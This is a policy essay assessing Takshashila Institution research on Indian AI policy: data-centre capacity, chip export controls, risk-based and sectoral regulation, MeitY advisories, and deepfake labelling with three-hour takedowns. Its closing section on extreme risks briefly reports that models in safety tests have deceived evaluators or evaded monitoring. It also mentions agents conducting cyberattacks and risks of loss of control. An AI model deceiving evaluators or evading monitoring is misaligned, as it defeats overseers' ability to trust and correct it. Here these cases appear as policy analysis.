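Sen estimates that India produces about 20% of the world's data but has only 1% of its data-centre capacity, or 1.2 gigawatts (capacity is measured by the power data centres need). A government white paper puts India's share of capacity at about 3%, according to DT Next's *Computing manufacturing pulls India back in AI race*. Sen wants at least 10–12 gigawatts by 2030. The Secretariat's *Cloud Ambitions, Ground Realities* projects 4.5–6.5 gigawatts.

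The IndiaAI Mission's 38,000 GPUs would need about 53 megawatts, less than 5% of India's existing data centre capacity. This estimate uses Sen's formula, which assumes that half of a data centre's power goes to chips drawing 700 watts each.

Sen attributes the low capacity mainly to low demand, because most Indian companies use foreign clouds. She opposes broad rules forcing companies to keep data in India, because they could raise costs and hinder trade, and would limit such rules to sectors like defence, finance and health. For other demand she looks to foreign customers, since building a data centre costs about $7 per watt in India, compared with $10 in the United States. Foreign states could also keep backups in India in "data embassies", which Singapore has considered.

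A tax holiday of 20 years or more for data centres also aims to attract foreign business. Foreign companies are building, as Goswami and colleagues predicted, but the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that they have been expanding in India since the late 2010s and that the 2025 announcements continue this trend. Confirming the prediction would require evidence that the new centres serve clients abroad and that the tax holiday made a difference.

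Foreign-owned data centres would bring investment and construction jobs, but they would not solve Nayara's problem, because Microsoft could have cut off the refiner just as easily if the servers had been in Mumbai. Nayara needed a supplier that did not have to comply with foreign sanctions, or a quick way to switch to one. If the tax holiday favours foreign cloud companies over Indian ones, it could make such a supplier less likely to emerge.

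Electricity is the other main obstacle. India's grid loses about 17% of its power in transmission and distribution, and power from diesel generators costs over three times as much as grid power. Sen would require data centres above 5 megawatts to buy bonds from NTPC, the state-owned power company, which would spend the money on renewable energy and the grid. Sen expects operators to get more reliable power as well as a return on the bonds, but the money would fund improvements across the grid, with no guarantee of better supply to any particular data centre.

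Sen's paper gives the capacity of India's largest data centre as under 6 megawatts. That is hard to believe, because the Secretariat counts about 270 centres with a total capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, which is an average of about 5.6 megawatts each. Sen's figure comes from a database of AI chip clusters, which leaves out ordinary data centres, so the bond rule would affect many more operators than her figure implies.

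Supplying data centres with water may be harder than supplying them with electricity. By Sen's figures, 10 gigawatts of data centres would use between 73 and 255 billion litres a year, as much as 1.5 to 5 million people use. Several of the states where data centres cluster, including Maharashtra and Tamil Nadu, are already very short of water.

### American export controls

*Computing for Power*, published in India's World, points out that India does not make cutting-edge AI chips. All of these plans therefore depend on being able to buy them. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies would have unrestricted access to advanced chips; about 150 countries, including India, would face quotas; and adversaries such as China and Russia would have no access. In April Reddy and colleagues warned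 that the rule could restrict India's access to computing and advanced models. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before it took effect, and has since used access to chips as a bargaining tool in trade and diplomacy.

Takshashila's publications differ on how much risk remains in India's access to computing. In October 2025 Sen wrote that access "does not pose a significant risk" as long as India can buy GPUs freely. Four months later Goswami and colleagues, including Sen, wrote that American-led controls still limit India's access to the newest chips and models. The end of the quotas supports Sen's earlier view, but India cannot control whether it can buy GPUs freely.

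India's diplomatic answer is to join Pax Silica, a group of countries that aims to build a trusted supply chain for chips. Membership might make a cut-off of chips less likely, but it would also tie India more closely to the country most able to impose one. If new sales were banned, India could rely on the GPUs it already has for a few years. As those GPUs fell behind newer ones, Indian developers would find it harder to train large models and might have to settle for the small ones that Takshashila recommended in 2024.

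## Rules for AI use: light-touch, risk-based and sectoral

Most people will encounter AI models through applications, such as those that decide loans or read chest scans. Takshashila's authors expect markets to shape most of this last stage of the supply chain, but want more caution where the stakes are high. *A Pathway to AI Governance* recommends "light-touch" regulation for cloud providers. For applications, Reddy and colleagues propose a "risk-based" approach, in which the level of caution depends on the kind of AI system and the sector. A language model that drafts advertisements would need less scrutiny than the same model summarising patients' records. Within a hospital, software that books appointments would need less scrutiny than software that looks for tumours.

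### A framework borrowed from the United States

Their model is the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It has four functions. An organisation "governs" by deciding who is responsible for AI risks, and "maps" by working out where it will use a system and whom the system could harm. It "measures" those harms by testing, and "manages" them by deciding what to fix, what to accept and what to abandon. For example, a clinic that finds its oral cancer screening tool misses more tumours in women than in men might have a doctor check every image until the developer fixes the tool. Reddy and colleagues would add regular consultation with developers, users and regulators, and periodic reviews as the technology changes.

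This is sensible advice for a clinic that wants to be careful, but it does little to stop a careless one. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate, so a country that turns the framework into policy has to settle that question itself. Reddy and colleagues set no risk tiers, name no enforcer and propose no penalties. By contrast, as Goswami and colleagues describe it, the EU's AI Act bans some uses, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, relies on national authorities and an EU AI Office for enforcement, and allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for banned uses. Even someone who thinks the European rules are far too heavy could ask who, under Takshashila's plan, would stop a lender from using a biased credit model.

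The NIST framework has also become a less suitable choice. In February 2026 Goswami and colleagues recorded that the Trump administration was revising it to remove references to diversity, fairness and bias. Biased decisions are among the harms that Reddy and colleagues fear most from AI applications, so the revision removes a part they need. India could keep using the 2023 text, but Reddy and colleagues recommend compliance with "global standards", and a single government can rewrite this one. Takshashila's authors are alert to that kind of dependence in chips and cloud services.

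### Society, state and market

The Takshashila Institution's *Artificial Intelligence through the Samaaj-Sarkaar-Bazaar Lens* (2025), a working paper by Arindam Goswami, comes closer to a legal structure. The Hindi words in the title mean society, state and market. Goswami puts society first and wants the state and the market to treat people as citizens with rights, rather than as subjects, as a state tends to, or as customers, as a market does.

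The state both regulates AI and uses it, which puts it in an awkward position. Goswami's example is the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, which lets the state exempt itself from duties it imposes on others. Goswami therefore wants civil society and independent experts to help oversee how the state deploys AI and handles complaints, so that officials, politicians and judges do not control the whole process.

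The main proposals on regulation are:

- Parliament should set out core principles on privacy, security, ethics and intellectual property, preferably in a single act.
- Each sector, such as financial technology, should have its own guidelines within that common framework.
- Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, should be mandatory.
- Disclosure by companies should be voluntary, with incentives for responsible development.
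- Communities should have a permanent role in making AI policy, as well as a way to complain afterwards.
- Researchers should have shared resources for work on AI safety.

Before adopting any rule, officials would assess how much it would reduce risk, how much it would add to the benefits of AI, and whether the state can carry it out.

The single act would give sectoral rules a common legal basis, which the Pathway paper lacks. Two of the other proposals conflict, because people can complain about a decision only if they know that software made it, and voluntary disclosure lets a company withhold that. "Mandatory" sandboxes could mean that regulators must offer them, which would put little burden on companies, or that companies must pass through one before launch. The second reading would turn the sandbox into a licence, a much heavier requirement than anything else in the paper.

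Goswami is too trusting of India's digital public infrastructure, the shared identity and payments systems on which private companies build services. The paper suggests connecting AI to these systems "without worrying too much about privacy", on the grounds that privacy is built into their base layers. But even when a payments system protects transactions from eavesdroppers, a lender with the customer's consent can still feed a year of them into an unfair model.

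### From permission to guidelines

While Takshashila was developing these ideas, the government changed its position on AI regulation several times. In April 2023 it told Parliament that it was not considering a law to regulate the growth of AI. Around the same time, according to the Carnegie Endowment, MeitY published a blueprint for a new Digital India Act that mentioned the "regulation of high-risk AI systems". The government then said little on the subject for almost a year.

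On 1 March 2024, MeitY issued an advisory telling platforms to get its "explicit permission" before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. It also told them to prevent bias and, as IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* explains, suggested a pop-up warning users that the output might be wrong. Amber Sinha called the advisory "a rushed foray into AI regulation" and, in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (2024), criticised its undefined terms and questioned its legal basis. The ministry had not explained how much testing a model needed to count as tested, and every large language model is unreliable to some degree.

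Two weeks later, on 15 March, the ministry replaced the advisory. The law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan found that the new version kept most of the earlier provisions, although commentators often describe the advisory as withdrawn. The ministry dropped the requirements to obtain permission and file a status report, but still asked for immediate compliance. Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, took the reversal as a sign of agility, though a start-up with a product ready to launch on 2 March would probably have disagreed.

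Takshashila's comments on the advisory appear in its annual report. In April 2025 Reddy and colleagues wrote that the advisory recommends labels for deepfakes and counted it as part of a "voluntary ethical framework". They did not discuss its permission requirement, although this was the nearest India had come to licensing AI models and the kind of rule that Takshashila fears will protect large companies from small ones. "Voluntary" is correct in law, since advisories are not binding, but companies still had reason to follow this one. The ministry tied it to the due diligence that India's IT Rules require of platforms, and a platform that fails in its due diligence can lose its protection from liability for what users post.

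In January 2025 a MeitY subcommittee published a more cautious draft report on AI governance. It proposed voluntary incident reporting and a technical secretariat to watch for AI risks and link industry with policymakers. Takshashila's brief response is again in the annual report, where Reddy and colleagues thought it remained to be seen how the state would build the capacity to carry out these proposals. The lawyer Rahul Matthan was more critical in a newspaper column, *The Report on AI Regulation*. Matthan liked the light-touch supervision but thought the subcommittee had relied too heavily on principles from the Global North, which could stifle innovation in India. The same criticism would apply to Takshashila's use of NIST.

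MeitY released the final India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. AZB & Partners' *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025) describes them as a mix of new institutions, voluntary measures and "techno-legal" tools, meaning software that builds compliance into a product's design. The institutions include an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy and an AI Safety Institute to test systems and develop standards. The committee that wrote the Guidelines saw no current need for a separate AI law.

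Matthan and Amlan Mohanty both sat on that committee. They had attended Takshashila's 2024 roundtable, but they had also worked on technology policy elsewhere for years, so their attendance is not evidence of where the committee got its ideas. In *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation* (2025), Matthan points out that the committee's document contains recommendations, which the government may or may not carry out.

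Goswami and colleagues discuss the Guidelines briefly in the 2026 annual report. They credit the committee with risk-based principles such as fairness and safety, and add that India still has no comprehensive law on AI risks such as bias or misinformation.

### The exception: labels and a three-hour deadline

The government has been much stricter about synthetic content. On 10 February 2026 it amended the IT Rules to cover "synthetically generated information", which includes deepfakes. Platforms must label such material and attach information about its origin, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. They must also take down flagged unlawful content within three hours. The previous limit was 36 hours, DW reported, and the authorities can order removal under any Indian law, including those on national security and public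 order.

In April 2025 Takshashila's researchers predicted, with moderate confidence, that regulators would concentrate on content "deemed harmful for the government or Indian society", and in February 2026 Goswami and colleagues marked the prediction as correct. They wrote little else about the new rules. They mention the labels, but their account of India leaves out the deadline.

The deadline deserves more attention than the labels. Platforms have three hours to act on an order, which leaves little time to check whether it is lawful, so the safe course is to remove the post. The Pathway warned that a state could use AI to stifle dissent. Here the state can do so by regulating AI, since a satirical video of a minister may well be synthetic and an official may well consider it a threat to public order. The rules also fit poorly with a risk-based framework, because the deadline is the same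 for a video of a fake bank manager asking for passwords as for one of a politician singing.

### How the annual reports score India

For the country scores in the annual reports, Takshashila's authors sort each government's measures under five headings and mark each heading out of 10.

| Criterion | What the authors look for |
|---|---|
| Transparency and accountability | Required evaluations, disclosure, licences, penalties and ways to complain |
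| Promotion of innovation | Public funding, few restrictions on entering the market, training, mature research |
| Geopolitical considerations | Secure access to the inputs of AI, and the power to deny them to others |
| Societal wellbeing | Protection from harm, and lower environmental costs |
| State capacity to govern | Money, institutions and skilled staff to enforce the rules |

The authors admit that their scoring is subjective, and one reason is that a measure often serves several aims. For example, the EU exempts open-source models from some of its duties, and the authors list this under both innovation and geopolitics. They explain their scores in words but publish no weights or points for individual measures, so another researcher could read the same laws and reach a different number. In 2025 they also scored eight companies, but they stopped a year later because the companies'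 approaches varied too much to measure, although the approaches of China and the EU vary at least as much.

The scores also measure effort more than results, which makes them less useful than the written findings. The first criterion, for example, covers how far a government's rules "attempt" to promote transparency. Goswami and colleagues note that China only weakly enforces its labelling rules for synthetic content, so a country can have demanding rules on paper but very little compliance.

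For India, those findings are that existing regulators in fields like finance and health deal with high-risk uses, that implementation otherwise relies on voluntary adoption, and that enforcement has no dedicated funding. The lack of funding matters a lot because an AI Governance Group without inspectors can publish standards but cannot find out who ignores them.

Sectoral regulation is stronger than this summary suggests. The securities regulator, SEBI, requires market participants to report their use of AI. According to Goswami and colleagues, the drug regulator, CDSCO, issued a directive in 2025 that puts diagnostic AI in Class C, for moderate to high risk. It requires makers to get a licence, validate the software on Indian patients, and monitor for harm after it goes on sale. The directive's legal force is unclear, because their report elsewhere lists CDSCO's rules as a voluntary framework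 and the document it cites is a draft. If the directive is binding, Indian health care already has the risk tiers and the enforcer that the Pathway paper leaves out.

A sectoral approach is harder to apply in fields that have no regulator. Reddy and colleagues name credit, hiring and law enforcement as areas where biased AI does damage. The central bank supervises lenders, but India has no equivalent regulator for recruitment software, and the police are part of the state that would regulate them. The courts may be next to get their own rules. The Takshashila Institution's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists a June 2026 response by Reddy to draft regulations for the use of AI in courts.

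### Whether anyone can grade the risks in advance

Sanjeev Sanyal, an economist on the prime minister's Economic Advisory Council, thinks risk tiers are a mistake. In a January 2024 paper with Pranav Sharma and Chirag Dudani, he argued that AI is a complex adaptive system, like a financial market. Its parts interact and small changes can have very large effects, so a regulator cannot know beforehand which systems are dangerous. He and his co-authors proposed partitions between systems to stop failures spreading, manual overrides, open audits, clear liability and a specialist regulator.

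Takshashila's own forecasting offers Sanyal some support. In 2025 its researchers predicted that thresholds based on computing power, which the EU uses to identify the riskiest general-purpose models, would lose relevance as smaller models improved. By 2026 the United States had dropped its threshold. The EU had kept one, but could also consider a model's tested capabilities and its number of users. The measure of risk that regulators had chosen in advance was going out of date within a couple of years.

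The argument is much weaker for particular uses. Takshashila's framework grades uses by their stakes, which are often predictable even when the system's behaviour is not. For example, nobody can list all the ways a cancer-screening tool might fail, but it is clear beforehand that a missed cancer can kill. Sanyal's remedies need a similar judgement, because somebody has to decide which systems should have a partition or an override and which, such as spam filters, should not.

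So the objection is strongest against tiers for general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can foresee. Reddy and colleagues say their framework covers these models too, but basing caution on the sector doesn't help with a model that every sector uses. Their periodic reviews would catch some problems, but probably after harm had begun.

### Voluntary rules and people's rights

Digital rights groups such as the Internet Freedom Foundation object that voluntary commitments leave people with nothing to enforce. The usual reply, which Goswami and colleagues report as India's position, is that existing law already deals with the harm when it happens. Fraud law, for example, still applies when a fraudster uses a deepfake.

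Relying on existing law works for fraud, but a light-touch policy has little existing law to rely on when AI discriminates in hiring. Suppose recruitment software rejects a woman because it learned from the records of a company that mostly hired men. She probably doesn't know that software made the decision. India's data protection Act gives her no right to have an automated decision explained, and the country has no general law against discrimination by private employers.

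The findings of Takshashila's researchers support the critics. Goswami and colleagues write that in 2025 "every major power chose innovation over accountability", and that AI companies tend to put speed ahead of safety. If so, voluntary codes will fail when following them costs money. A defender of light regulation could answer that India has few people able to enforce complex rules, and that badly enforced rules mostly burden honest companies. This is a good argument for few binding rules. A duty to tell people when software has made an important decision about them would cost little to follow and be fairly easy to check, but neither the Pathway paper nor the 2025 working paper proposes one.

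### Extreme risks

The Pathway dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Under the heading "AI Hype and Doomerism", it said that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk were hyping speculative threats. It also discussed the March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. It agreed with *AI Snake Oil*, a book project sceptical of claims about AI, that the letter exaggerated hypothetical risks and ignored real ones: over-reliance on inaccurate tools, the centralisation of power, and near-term security risks.

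This was a defensible reading in 2023, when chatbots could do little without a person directing them. It is much harder to defend at the end of 2026. AI agents now carry out long technical tasks on their own, including cyberattacks, and in safety tests some models have deceived their evaluators or evaded monitoring. Researchers can now observe early forms of the behaviour that worried the letter's signatories, so "hypothetical" is no longer the right word for it, though this doesn't prove that a catastrophe is likely. The contrast between speculative and real risks no longer holds either, because an agent's ability to break into a network without help is a near-term security risk, and a loss of control would require the same ability.

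Takshashila's position has shifted a little. In the 2025 working paper, Goswami, who did not co-write Pathway, lists existential risks first among four kinds of risk that regulators should weigh. The existential risks include loss of control over advanced systems, misaligned artificial general intelligence (a system as capable as people that pursues the wrong goals), and the collapse of automated financial systems, which would be a disaster of a very different size. Goswami does not estimate how likely any of them is. None of the predictions in the 2026 annual report is about loss of control.

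Two newspaper articles from 2026 suggest what the researchers now focus on. In August Goswami published "Govern AI where it can actually hurt you" in Firstpost, a title that emphasises present harms. In September Reddy wrote in The Indian Express that the United States and China were unlikely to limit the development of more capable systems, a forecast that someone who took extreme risks very seriously could share.

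If Reddy is right, India can't count on others to slow down, and its own framework has a gap. Sectoral regulators deal with AI where it is used, such as in a bank or a hospital. But a developer may lose control of a model during training or testing, before it reaches any sector, and most likely in another country. The AI Safety Institute is the only Indian body whose remit comes close to this problem, and its standards are so far voluntary.
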